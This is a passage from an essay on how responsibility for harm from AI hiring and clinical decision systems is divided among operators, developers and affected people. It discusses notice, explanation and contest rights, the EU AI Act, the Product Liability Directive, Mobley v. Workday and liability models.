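The Act defines a reporting agency as someone who, for a fee, regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information about people to supply reports to others. A company that searches the internet for information about each applicant and sells the results plainly does this, while one that only sells spreadsheet software does not, even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to rank applicants. The difficult case is a company that scores only what the applicant submitted, but with a model it trained on other people's careers. In 2024 the Consumer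 Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers the Act, issued guidance that such a company could count as a reporting agency. It withdrew the guidance in 2025, so the applicants must rely mainly on the wording of the Act.

The case began in California state court and is now in federal court there. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the main question as undecided on 1 October.

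Where the data came from may settle the legal question, but it matters much less morally. Suppose an applicant spent two years caring for her father, and a model wrongly treats the gap on her CV as a sign that she is unreliable. The fact that she supplied the CV herself does not weaken her complaint.

### Notice, explanation and the chance to object

People affected by a recommendation could have a right to know that a system was involved, to hear why the decision went against them, and to contest it. The case for the first right is the simplest, because the other two are nearly useless without it. A Senate report on the 1970 Act observed that someone who doesn't know that a report caused their rejection can't "tell his side of the story". Kistler said, "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me."

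Even if applicants have never had a right to know how a manager reached a decision, it can matter to them whether the manager used software, because a widely used system can repeat the same mistake. Suppose that each of ten employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten follow one score that has a 20% chance of being wrong about her, the chance is one in five. Real employers fall somewhere in between, and a system may score her differently for different jobs. But someone in her position has a special reason to know what the ten rejections have in common, as did Spring, who lost three opportunities because of one reference.

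If the hospital has to answer for the harm to the sepsis patient even when nobody was at fault, it also owes him an explanation that goes beyond telling him a system flagged him.

People have a right to contest a decision partly because they often have information that nobody else involved has. Marek could have told the manager within a minute that three colleagues used his login. Some people would go further and say that a decision-maker should hear him even if it makes no difference to the result, because he is someone who can answer an accusation. That seems right when the decision implies criticism of the person affected. It's less convincing when a system ranks someone eleventh of a thousand applicants and the firm interviews ten, since nobody has accused that applicant of anything.

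### Gaming, cost and explanations that don't help

Disclosure can teach people how to cheat. If a benefits agency announces that it examines only claims above £900, many people will soon claim just under that amount. This is a good reason to keep the threshold secret, but not to hide from a claimant that a system flagged him because of a second job he never had, since correcting a false record isn't cheating. Disclosure also does little harm if the only way to improve a score is to do something worthwhile, such as finish a qualification. A hiring score that rises when applicants add the word "leadership" to their CVs is a poor score anyway, and applicants who can pay for coaching will probably learn the trick whether or not the employer reveals it.

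The time required is a better objection to individual explanations than to notice. Suppose an employer rejects 1,000 applicants. Adding a sentence to the rejection email takes almost no time, but a 15-minute explanation for each applicant would take 250 hours. If the employer explains its decision only to those who ask, and 50 do, it needs 12.5 hours, probably far less than it saved by using the system. In a hospital, the main problem may be delay. Clinicians should not delay treatment for suspected sepsis while the patient decides whether to contest the alert, so most of what the patient is owed has to come afterwards.

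The objection that explanations often don't help is harder to answer. Someone who hears that her "career trajectory" lowered her score can't check a fact, dispute an inference or do better next time. She may even stop asking questions because the phrase sounds like a reason.

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that what counts as an explanation depends on who receives it, and that a patient may learn enough by hearing that experts classified the system's data, or that its designers adjusted it to avoid missing cases. These facts can establish trust, which is the paper's test of a successful explanation in this setting. It also cites research in which patients cared less about explanations when they had to weigh them against accuracy.

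Patients' trust seems the wrong measure of an explanation, because a hospital could win it with a friendly leaflet about a system that doesn't work. The explanation should give the patient a good reason to trust the system. Still, patients may be right to prefer accuracy to explanation before treatment, when they mostly want to get well. After an injury, a patient wants to know what happened to him, and a general account of how experts labelled the data doesn't explain that. Most patients may therefore find an accurate system acceptable even if nobody can explain it, but those it harms won't be able to find out why.

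### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act creates a right to explanation that covers advice as well as automation. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from the deploying institution if these conditions hold:

1. The institution made a decision about the person on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and some kinds of policing. Article 86 leaves out the systems on the list that manage critical infrastructure.
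2. The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
3. The person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The institution must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. National or EU law can restrict this right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Under a separate rule in Article 26, an institution that uses a listed system to make or assist decisions about people must tell them it is using the system.

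Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it covers decisions by an official who reads every file and agrees with the score 98 times out of 100. Those decisions could fall outside the British safeguards for automated decisions. But Article 86 gives the affected person no power to change the result, so anyone who finds a mistake needs another law, or the institution's goodwill, to get it corrected.

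The duty also falls on the institution, not the developer. Suppose an employer writes, "The system scored you two out of five, and we interviewed only people who scored four or more." This describes the system's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but it doesn't explain why the applicant scored two. In *SCHUFA*, the lender likewise lacked the information the applicant needed. An institution that has to give such explanations would be wise to demand better information from its supplier before it buys, and prompting institutions to do this may be the article's most useful effect.

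Article 86 probably wouldn't cover the sepsis patient. Medical AI usually counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device, not because it appears in Annex III. Annex III does include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, but a ward alert probably isn't one.

Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems.

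### Past conduct and honest answers

Affected people are responsible for some of what an adviser reports about them, but that doesn't make them responsible for whatever others conclude from it. Spring did try to sell a client a highly unsuitable policy. He had to answer for that, and Scottish Amicable could reasonably have rejected him because of it. But he wasn't responsible for Guardian's claim that he was dishonest, or for losing three opportunities because of that claim.

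People can also be responsible for the information they give. Suppose the nurse asks the man on the ward whether he has ever had heart trouble, and he says no because he's afraid of a longer stay. If he knew he had heart trouble, understood why she was asking and was well enough to answer, he is partly to blame for what follows. His lie gives the nurse a much better excuse, but not a developer who never tested the model on people with heart failure, since the same thing would have happened to a patient who didn't know he had it.

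It is sometimes unreasonable to expect the affected person to be honest. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* discusses programmes that predict a patient's risk of misusing opioids and may lead doctors to deny pain relief to people who need it. A patient in severe pain who once misused opioids has reason to fear that an honest answer will leave her without treatment. If she hides her history, she makes it harder for the doctor to treat her safely, but the clinic shares the blame because it gave her this choice. A person also can't have answered carelessly if she was never asked. If the allegations about Eightfold are true, some applicants' scores depend on data that they never submitted and couldn't have checked.

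A bad report can also make an honest person look dishonest. In *Cox*, Cox told his interviewer about a serious dispute, a disciplinary situation and an agreed reference. The interviewer decided that Cox had misled him only after Sun Alliance's manager spoke so freely that an agreed reference seemed impossible. The insurer argued that Cox had lost his job because he wasn't frank at the interview. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the careless reference had itself caused the apparent lack of frankness. A doctor who doubts a patient's account of her pain because of a high opioid score risks making the interviewer's mistake. He can't use those doubts as evidence that the score was right, because the score caused them.

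### Patients as co-reasoners

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* proposes that patients should help doctors interpret an AI system's output. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, the paper calls them "fellow workers" in reasoning. Patients who merely state their preferences tell the doctor what they want, whereas fellow workers also ask questions, test claims and supply facts. The case for this as a remedy for automation bias can be set out in steps:

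1. Doctors sometimes drop a correct judgment of their own in favour of a wrong recommendation.
2. Warning doctors about this, or making them more accountable, has had little success.
3. People reason more carefully when they know that they'll have to give reasons but don't know exactly which ones.
4. A patient who asks questions puts the doctor in that position.
5. So involving patients may reduce automation bias.

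The last step is only a hope, since the paper reports no experiment in which patients' questions reduced automation bias. The paper argues that patients would succeed where other forms of accountability have mostly failed, because a conversation exerts a different, more dynamic kind of pressure. That's possible, but a doctor with a fluent explanation on the screen could just read it out.

The proposal is more convincing where patients know something relevant. Hospitals can also use that knowledge when designing a system. The paper quotes a clinician who doubted that patients could grasp "uncertainty" as one tool presented it, and points out that the tool's designers could test this claim by talking to patients.

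The paper considers the objection that this is too demanding, especially for patients with limited capacity. It replies that the ideal has to fit alongside other concerns, such as efficiency, and that hospitals can vary how they apply it by setting. A man with a high fever at three in the morning can't contribute much, but a hospital could ask former patients to help decide what its nurses should check before they start fluids. The proposal also assumes that the operator is on the affected person's side. A defendant can hardly reason as a fellow worker with a judge who is deciding whether to jail him, and a lawyer would help him more.

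A more serious worry is that patients who take part in the reasoning will be blamed for the result. The paper responds by using the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between answerability and accountability. Treating someone as *answerable* means addressing them as a person who can respond to reasons, while holding them *accountable* means making them liable to sanctions when things go wrong. The paper proposes making patients answerable without making them more accountable.

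That position is coherent, but a hospital could easily abandon it. Suppose the nurse's notes say "discussed alert with patient, patient agreed to fluids". After the injury, the hospital's lawyers could use that sentence to defend it, although the man had no way to judge the alert. His agreement shows at most that he accepted the risks explained to him. A hospital that wants patients to ask questions should make clear that asking doesn't shift any of its responsibility for checking the system onto them.

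### When someone doesn't appeal

Institutions often point out that the affected person could have appealed, though most people don't, as the figures in the nH Predict dispute suggest. Failing to appeal shifts blame to her only if she met the same conditions of control and knowledge that apply to operators. She must have known about the decision, had some reason to think it was wrong, known that she could appeal, and been able to do so without unreasonable expense or effort. An applicant who gets a polite rejection and has never heard of the company that scored her does not meet most of these conditions.

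Suppose a benefits agency wrongly stops a man's payments because its system has confused him with someone else. The letter explains the mistake clearly enough for him to recognise it, and says that he can correct it with a free telephone call. He is well and understands the letter, but he puts off calling for six months because he dislikes paperwork. He is partly responsible for how long he went without money, and the agency might fairly resist paying him extra compensation for the later months. But the agency still has to answer for confusing him with someone else, because it had already wronged him when the letter arrived. He also mostly harmed himself, so it would be odd to blame him as we blame someone who harms another person.

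The excuse is even weaker when an institution relies on appeals to find its mistakes. It might reject 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If half of those 100 learn that a system was involved, half of those 50 find out that they can object, and one in five of those 25 does, only five mistakes come to light. An institution that counts successful appeals would conclude that 99.5% of its rejections were right, when the true figure is 90%. To know how often it's wrong, it has to check a random sample of decisions itself rather than rely on the people it rejected, particularly if it never told them about the system.

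### Being judged by what other people did

Even a person with an accurate record and every opportunity to appeal may object that being judged by a score makes them answer for other people's behaviour. If a court's system estimates a defendant's risk of a new arrest at 30%, then roughly 30 of every 100 people with similar records were arrested again. The defendant hasn't done what those 30 did. If the judge jails everyone with that score, about 70 of every 100 will lose their freedom although they would not have been arrested again.

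If this were an objection to prediction in general, it would also rule out sepsis scores, which depend on what happened to other patients. Nobody thinks a nurse who uses one is holding a man answerable for those patients' infections, and evidence about similar cases is often the best there is. But the patient's treatment is meant to help him and implies no criticism, while the defendant loses his freedom for other people's benefit.

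The objection is right if the judge treats the score as an accusation. The defendant can answer for his earlier convictions, because he committed those offences, but not for the part of the score that comes from his age or for a crime he hasn't committed. If the court jails him anyway, his detention is best compared to quarantine, in which the state confines people who may be infectious although they have done nothing wrong. The state should keep such confinement short and decent, and should not suggest that the people confined deserve it. It may also owe them compensation, since everyone else benefits.

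More data won't remove the problem, because even a model with hundreds of predictors compares the defendant with other people, though in a smaller and more similar group. He may be able to show that he differs from them in a way the model can't take into account. Perhaps he missed two hearings because he had no transport, and his sister has since moved in with him and will drive him to court. The judge can consider this only if someone tells the defendant that his missed hearings raised the score and lets him reply before the decision.

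## Ways to divide responsibility in advance

A defendant can correct a misleading score before his hearing only if someone already has the job of telling him about it. The man with the failing heart would find it easier to get answers and money if, before switching the system on, the hospital and the developer had settled what each would owe him. One option is to leave full responsibility with the operator, and another is for clinicians and developers to agree on a division. The law could also make the hospital or the developer pay for harm regardless of fault, and designers could aim for what philosophers call meaningful human control.

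These proposals differ most over errors that nobody could have foreseen, so they are worth testing on both versions of the sepsis case. In the new-drug version, an antiviral raised the patient's score, an effect nobody knew about. In the ignored-report version, a product manager at the developer had a report of similar false alerts but didn't warn customers.

### Mapping the sepsis case

Porter and colleagues have a method for laying out such cases. You start from the harm and work back through its causes, then add the duties that came with each party's role, then legal liability, and finally moral responsibility. They keep a system's outputs separate from human decisions because investigators who trace a harm to an output still have to ask who had a duty concerning it.

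They try the method on an invented collision at sea. A crewless ship loses contact with its remote operator and starts to steer itself. Salt covers its cameras, it fails to identify another vessel, and the collision kills several of that vessel's crew. The operator isn't responsible for failing to steer, since no signal could reach the ship. But drawing the map raises the question of whether the operator could have sounded an alarm. In the sepsis case, the map similarly draws attention to the call that the nurse could have made to a doctor.

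| What happened | Who had a duty concerning it | New-drug version | Ignored-report version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model overestimated the man's risk | Developer: test the model and warn of known errors | Duty met | Duty breached |
| The alert told the nurse to start fluids | Hospital: choose a sensible threshold, wording and protocol | Probably met | Probably met, as nobody had warned it |
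| The nurse ordered the fluids | Nurse: examine the man first. Hospital: give her time to do it | Met | Met, if she examined him |

If everyone met their duties, as in the new-drug version, nobody was negligent, and a patient who can sue only for negligence gets nothing.

Dividing responsibility in advance can change people's duties and determine who pays for harm, but it can't change what caused the harm or what anyone knew at the time. It can also affect blame, because on Porter and colleagues' account, people deserve blame only if they fell short of a moral duty or of the care we generally expect. A hospital that gives its nurses a new duty therefore also gives them a new way to be at fault, so it should first make sure they can carry out that duty.

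### The operator keeps full responsibility

A recent case for leaving responsibility with clinicians comes from Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*. They build on the work of Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who saw medicine as a moral practice in which clinicians publicly commit themselves to the good of the sick. The argument goes roughly like this:

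1. A clinician has to work out what can be wrong with a patient, what can be done, and what *should* be done.
2. AI systems can help with what can be done, but deciding what should be done means weighing the medical facts together with this patient's values and circumstances.
3. Only a moral agent can take responsibility for such a decision. A moral agent understands moral norms, acts consciously and assumes responsibility, and AI systems do none of these.
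4. So the clinician must make the decision, and her accountability for it can't pass to the system.

They conclude that hospitals should put clinical judgment first, never force clinicians to automate, and be open with patients about the use of AI.

Even if all of this is right, it shows only that the *system* can't take over the clinician's responsibility. The developer's engineers and managers and the people who run the hospital are moral agents too. "Only a moral agent can decide" implies "the operator bears full responsibility" only if nobody else made a decision that mattered. In the sepsis case that's false, because other people chose the threshold and tested the model.

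The proposal also places a heavy burden on clinicians. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that a clinician who refuses without justification to use a tool that evidence shows to reduce errors fails in her professional responsibility. But Smith and colleagues think clinicians would be justified in not using such systems at all if they had to take all the responsibility for errors they can't detect. It seems unfair to require a nurse to use the system and also to take all the blame for its mistakes.

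A nurse's authority to overrule the system doesn't protect her from every mistake. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians tend to accept a system's advice uncritically when it confirms their first impression. This leads to errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. For example, a nurse who already suspects sepsis sees no reason to overrule an alert that agrees with her.

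Under this proposal, the patient in the new-drug version bears the loss himself because the nurse was careful. In the ignored-report version, he has a good complaint against the developer, but the proposal directs him to the nurse, who becomes a liability sink.

The developer's incentives are even worse. Suppose an error in the model will injure five patients in its last year on sale, each injury costs £100,000 in compensation, and a fix costs £200,000. The fix would save £300,000 overall. But if hospitals pay all the compensation on their clinicians' behalf, the developer saves £200,000 by leaving the error in place, unless it expects to lose customers. Smith and colleagues note that companies may knowingly sell faulty products when paying for lawsuits is cheaper than fixing the fault. They add that professional regulators can remove a bad clinician from practice, but nothing comparable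 exists for the companies that build these systems.

### An agreed division

Smith and colleagues propose that clinicians, hospitals and developers agree before deployment on criteria for sharing responsibility. Each party would answer for its own actions, so the shares would vary from one incident to the next. The parties would also share the cost of compensation, perhaps by pooling insurance. Clinicians from outside the company that built the system would review it before anyone used it on patients.

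Their example is a real model, never deployed in a hospital, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it might have sent home people who needed intensive care. Smith and colleagues would hold the clinician responsible for such a mistake because she should have known that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and would also hold the developer responsible because it didn't make sure that the model identified these patients as high-risk.

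Smith and colleagues think that a developer that warns users to double-check everything reduces its responsibility but doesn't eliminate it, because it can foresee that clinicians will miss some errors. They call the outputs of a learning system "foreseeably unforeseeable", which is close to Thompson's point about kinds of mistake. They treat the company as a single responsible party, partly because it would be nearly impossible to tell which engineer caused a given error.

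How well this works depends on the size of the shares. In the example above, a developer that pays 30% of the compensation would owe £150,000, which is less than the fix costs. At 50% it would owe £250,000, which is more than the fix costs, so it would have a reason to fix the error. A large supplier negotiating with a small hospital may well be able to keep its share so low that it never has a financial reason to fix errors.

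Pooled insurance helps with errors that nobody could foresee. If 100 hospitals each contribute £10,000 a year, the pool can pay ten patients £100,000 each without first finding someone at fault. But premiums should depend on each system's record, because charging careless and careful developers the same amount weakens the incentive to be careful.

Sharing responsibility can also leave everyone waiting for someone else to act. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) compares this to the bystander effect, in which people fail to help because many others could. It argues that responsibility gaps in clinical AI result from managing the spread of responsibility badly and aren't inevitable. Responsibility is already complicated in German hospitals, where the head physician is legally responsible for a department and the management for staff and equipment, yet a patient may also sue the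 attending physician personally. An agreement that said only "the parties share responsibility for safety" would make this worse. Naming a person at the developer who must warn every customer within a day of a serious report would be much more useful, and might have saved the patient in the ignored-report version.

A contract between the hospital and the developer can determine which of them finally pays, but the patient is not a party to it, so it can't take away his complaint against either, just as the consultant's contract couldn't take away Marek's. The agreement should give him one place to claim compensation and leave the hospital and the developer to work out their shares afterwards.

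### Liability regardless of fault

Under strict liability, whoever causes a certain kind of harm pays for it even if they took every reasonable care. Bleher and Braun cite an example from the philosopher Daniel Tigard: people hold pet owners responsible for the damage their animals do, even when the owner had no direct control over the animal. A hospital that uses a sepsis model, or the developer that sells it, could be held liable in the same way.

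In the new-drug version, the hospital or the developer would pay, although neither did anything wrong. That seems fair, because both benefit from the system and can spread the cost over many patients or customers, while the patient would otherwise bear all of it. The rule also gives the payer a reason to look for undiscovered errors. The patient can get his money without anyone having to call the nurse careless, but he may get less of an explanation, since a company that pays without a dispute doesn't have to say what went wrong.

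The details affect incentives a good deal. Suppose the hospital must pay for every injury from unnecessary fluids but not for sepsis that the system misses. The stricter of the two thresholds considered earlier would then cost the hospital less, but the system would miss 15 more cases of sepsis per 1,000 patients. Making the hospital pay for missed cases too would correct this, but it would then risk paying for deaths that would have happened without any system. It might reasonably decide that having no system was safer for its budget, even if patients were better off with one.

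Another choice is who pays when a patient is harmed. The developer knows the model best and can fix it for every hospital at once, but the hospital sets the threshold and decides how many patients each nurse has. If only the developer pays, the hospital has less reason to hire another nurse. The patient would be best off if he could claim compensation from either.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control.

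The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. For example, doctors have a strong reason not to give a lot of fluid to someone with heart failure, so the recommendation should change when the record mentions heart failure. If the system recommends starting fluids regardless, it fails this condition even if the nurse can override the recommendation.

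The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. That person could be an engineer or a hospital manager rather than the nurse.

On this account, human approval of every output is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A nurse who clicks "confirm" on a number she can't check adds little, as attempts to measure operators' contributions suggest. Omeljančiuk and colleagues use "meaningful human control" more narrowly, to mean a clinician's authority over the system's outputs and her room to deliberate about them. A hospital that promises meaningful human control could therefore mean a better-designed system or just that the nurse is in charge.

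Designing for control would probably have prevented some injuries in the ignored-report version, because someone who understood the model and expected to answer for it would have had a reason to act on the report. It does less in the new-drug version, because nobody can make a system respond to an unknown effect. It also doesn't settle who should pay compensation. A company could meet the tracing condition on paper by appointing a safety officer who understands the model but has no power to delay a release. If the model then hurts someone, the officer is a moral crumple zone. Whoever fills this role needs the authority to switch the system off.

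| Proposal | Main duty | Who pays in the new-drug version | Incentives | What the patient can recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator keeps responsibility | Nurse catches the system's mistakes | Nobody, so the patient bears the loss | Nurse protects herself; developer has little reason to fix errors | Compensation if he proves the nurse was negligent |
| Agreed division | Each party does the tasks listed for it | The insurance pool, if there is one | Depend on the shares and premiums | Whatever the agreement offers, plus his ordinary legal claims |
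| Liability regardless of fault | Hospital or developer pays for harm | Hospital or developer | Payer looks for unknown errors, but may avoid useful systems | Compensation without proof of carelessness |
| Meaningful human control | Designers make the system respond to the right reasons; someone understands it | Left open | Someone expects to answer for the system | An explanation, but money only under other rules |

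### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, an approach close to meaningful human control. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop them. Under Article 26, an institution deploying such a system must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and report serious incidents.

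Neither article gives the nurse a legal duty of her own. If she had seven patients and no training on what the model misses, the hospital would struggle to show that it had given her the necessary support. But the articles don't cover who compensates the patient, and a developer could make it technically possible to override the model on a ward where nobody has time to do so.

Neither article applies yet. On 24 July 2026, nine days before the Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect, the EU published an amendment postponing them (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (European Parliament, *AI Act*, timeline updated October 2026). The delay covers the duties of deploying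 institutions as well as developers (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the European Commission can limit the Act where a sector's own law has similar requirements, so a sepsis model that counts as a medical device may wait longer or face different rules.

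### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive comes closer to liability regardless of fault. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The person still has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm the directive covers, and that the defect caused it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

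In the version where the report was ignored, this would help the patient a lot. He wouldn't have to find out what the product manager did with the report, and the developer couldn't reduce what it owes him by pointing out that a nurse started the drip. A contract with the hospital couldn't limit his claim either.

In the new-drug version, however, the developer might well escape liability, because nobody knew what the antiviral did to the blood value. A manufacturer generally has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time wasn't enough to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. If the defence succeeded, the patient would again get nothing. Under the directive, then, injured people don't have to prove fault, but they may get no compensation for errors that nobody could have foreseen.

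It also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, and damage to property or data. An applicant who loses a job because of a biased score can't claim under it for that loss alone.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in the United States is testing whether discrimination law applies to the developer of hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that it only sells software and isn't the employer.

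In U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the main claims. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents.
2. A company becomes an agent in this sense if an employer delegates a traditional employer's function to it.
3. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to advance are traditional functions of an employer.
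4. Mobley plausibly alleges that employers delegated these functions to Workday's tools, and it makes no difference that software carries them out instead of a person.
5. So Workday may be liable as an agent.

Lin contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and then excludes everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because its software takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

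Lin also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and the employers who use it don't know. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agent liability, nobody would be liable. Herbert's position is similar to the employers', since he rejected April without knowing that the system was biased. The agent rule gives someone like April a party to sue, and the employer still can't escape liability by delegating.

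But the rule depends on whether the operator delegates the decision. If Herbert reads every application and uses the ranking as one consideration among several, a vendor could argue that he never handed over the decision. As in the *SCHUFA* case, a developer's legal position would then depend on how heavily its customers rely on its advice, and the developer doesn't fully control that. This is a morally strange place to draw the line, because the developer is just as careless about bias whether or not Herbert reads the applications.

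The order decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*). In 2026, a judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

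More than 15,000 applicants are now involved in the AI hiring bias case against Workday. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Workday asked the court on 10 November to break up the group, and that a hearing is set for 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds, each applicant would have to sue alone. Few people would do that over one lost job, and a company that expects few lawsuits has less reason to test its software.

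Mills also describes a Connecticut law that applies to employers. Since 1 October 2026, they can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of automated hiring technology. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but doesn't have to, so employers have some reason to test but no guarantee that testing will protect them.

### When nobody can reconstruct the decision

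These rules work only if someone can find out what happened. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) points out that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. An AI-assisted decision may involve several models, data sources and suppliers, each with part of the record. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that produced a particular result. Suppliers also update their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

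Suppose the hospital's log shows that the man's risk was 78% at 2:14 a.m. and that the nurse ordered fluids at 2:19. The developer updated the model in March, and a hospital technician changed the threshold in May without writing it down. The hospital can't tell whether the old model would also have flagged him. The developer can say that it tested the model on people with heart failure, but not whether it tested the version that ran that night.

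The gap weakens an agreed division of responsibility most, because the parties can't apply their criteria without knowing whose change caused the alert. Under strict liability, the patient needn't show who was careless, but he still has to link the harm to the system. The nurse is in the worst position because the log records her name and the time of her order, so the evidence against her is complete even if nobody can reconstruct the alert.

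Current rules only partly ensure that records will be available when someone sues. Article 26 of the AI Act will require institutions to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. But the Product Liability Directive gives people three years to sue from when they learn of the harm, the defect and who is liable, so if a patient sues after eighteen months, the hospital may have already lawfully deleted the log. Developers do have a good reason to keep records, because the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the patient has a plausible claim, and presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply.

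When a hospital buys the system, it can also require the supplier to save the model version, the threshold and the inputs with every alert, keep these records for as long as a patient could sue, and hand them over after an injury.
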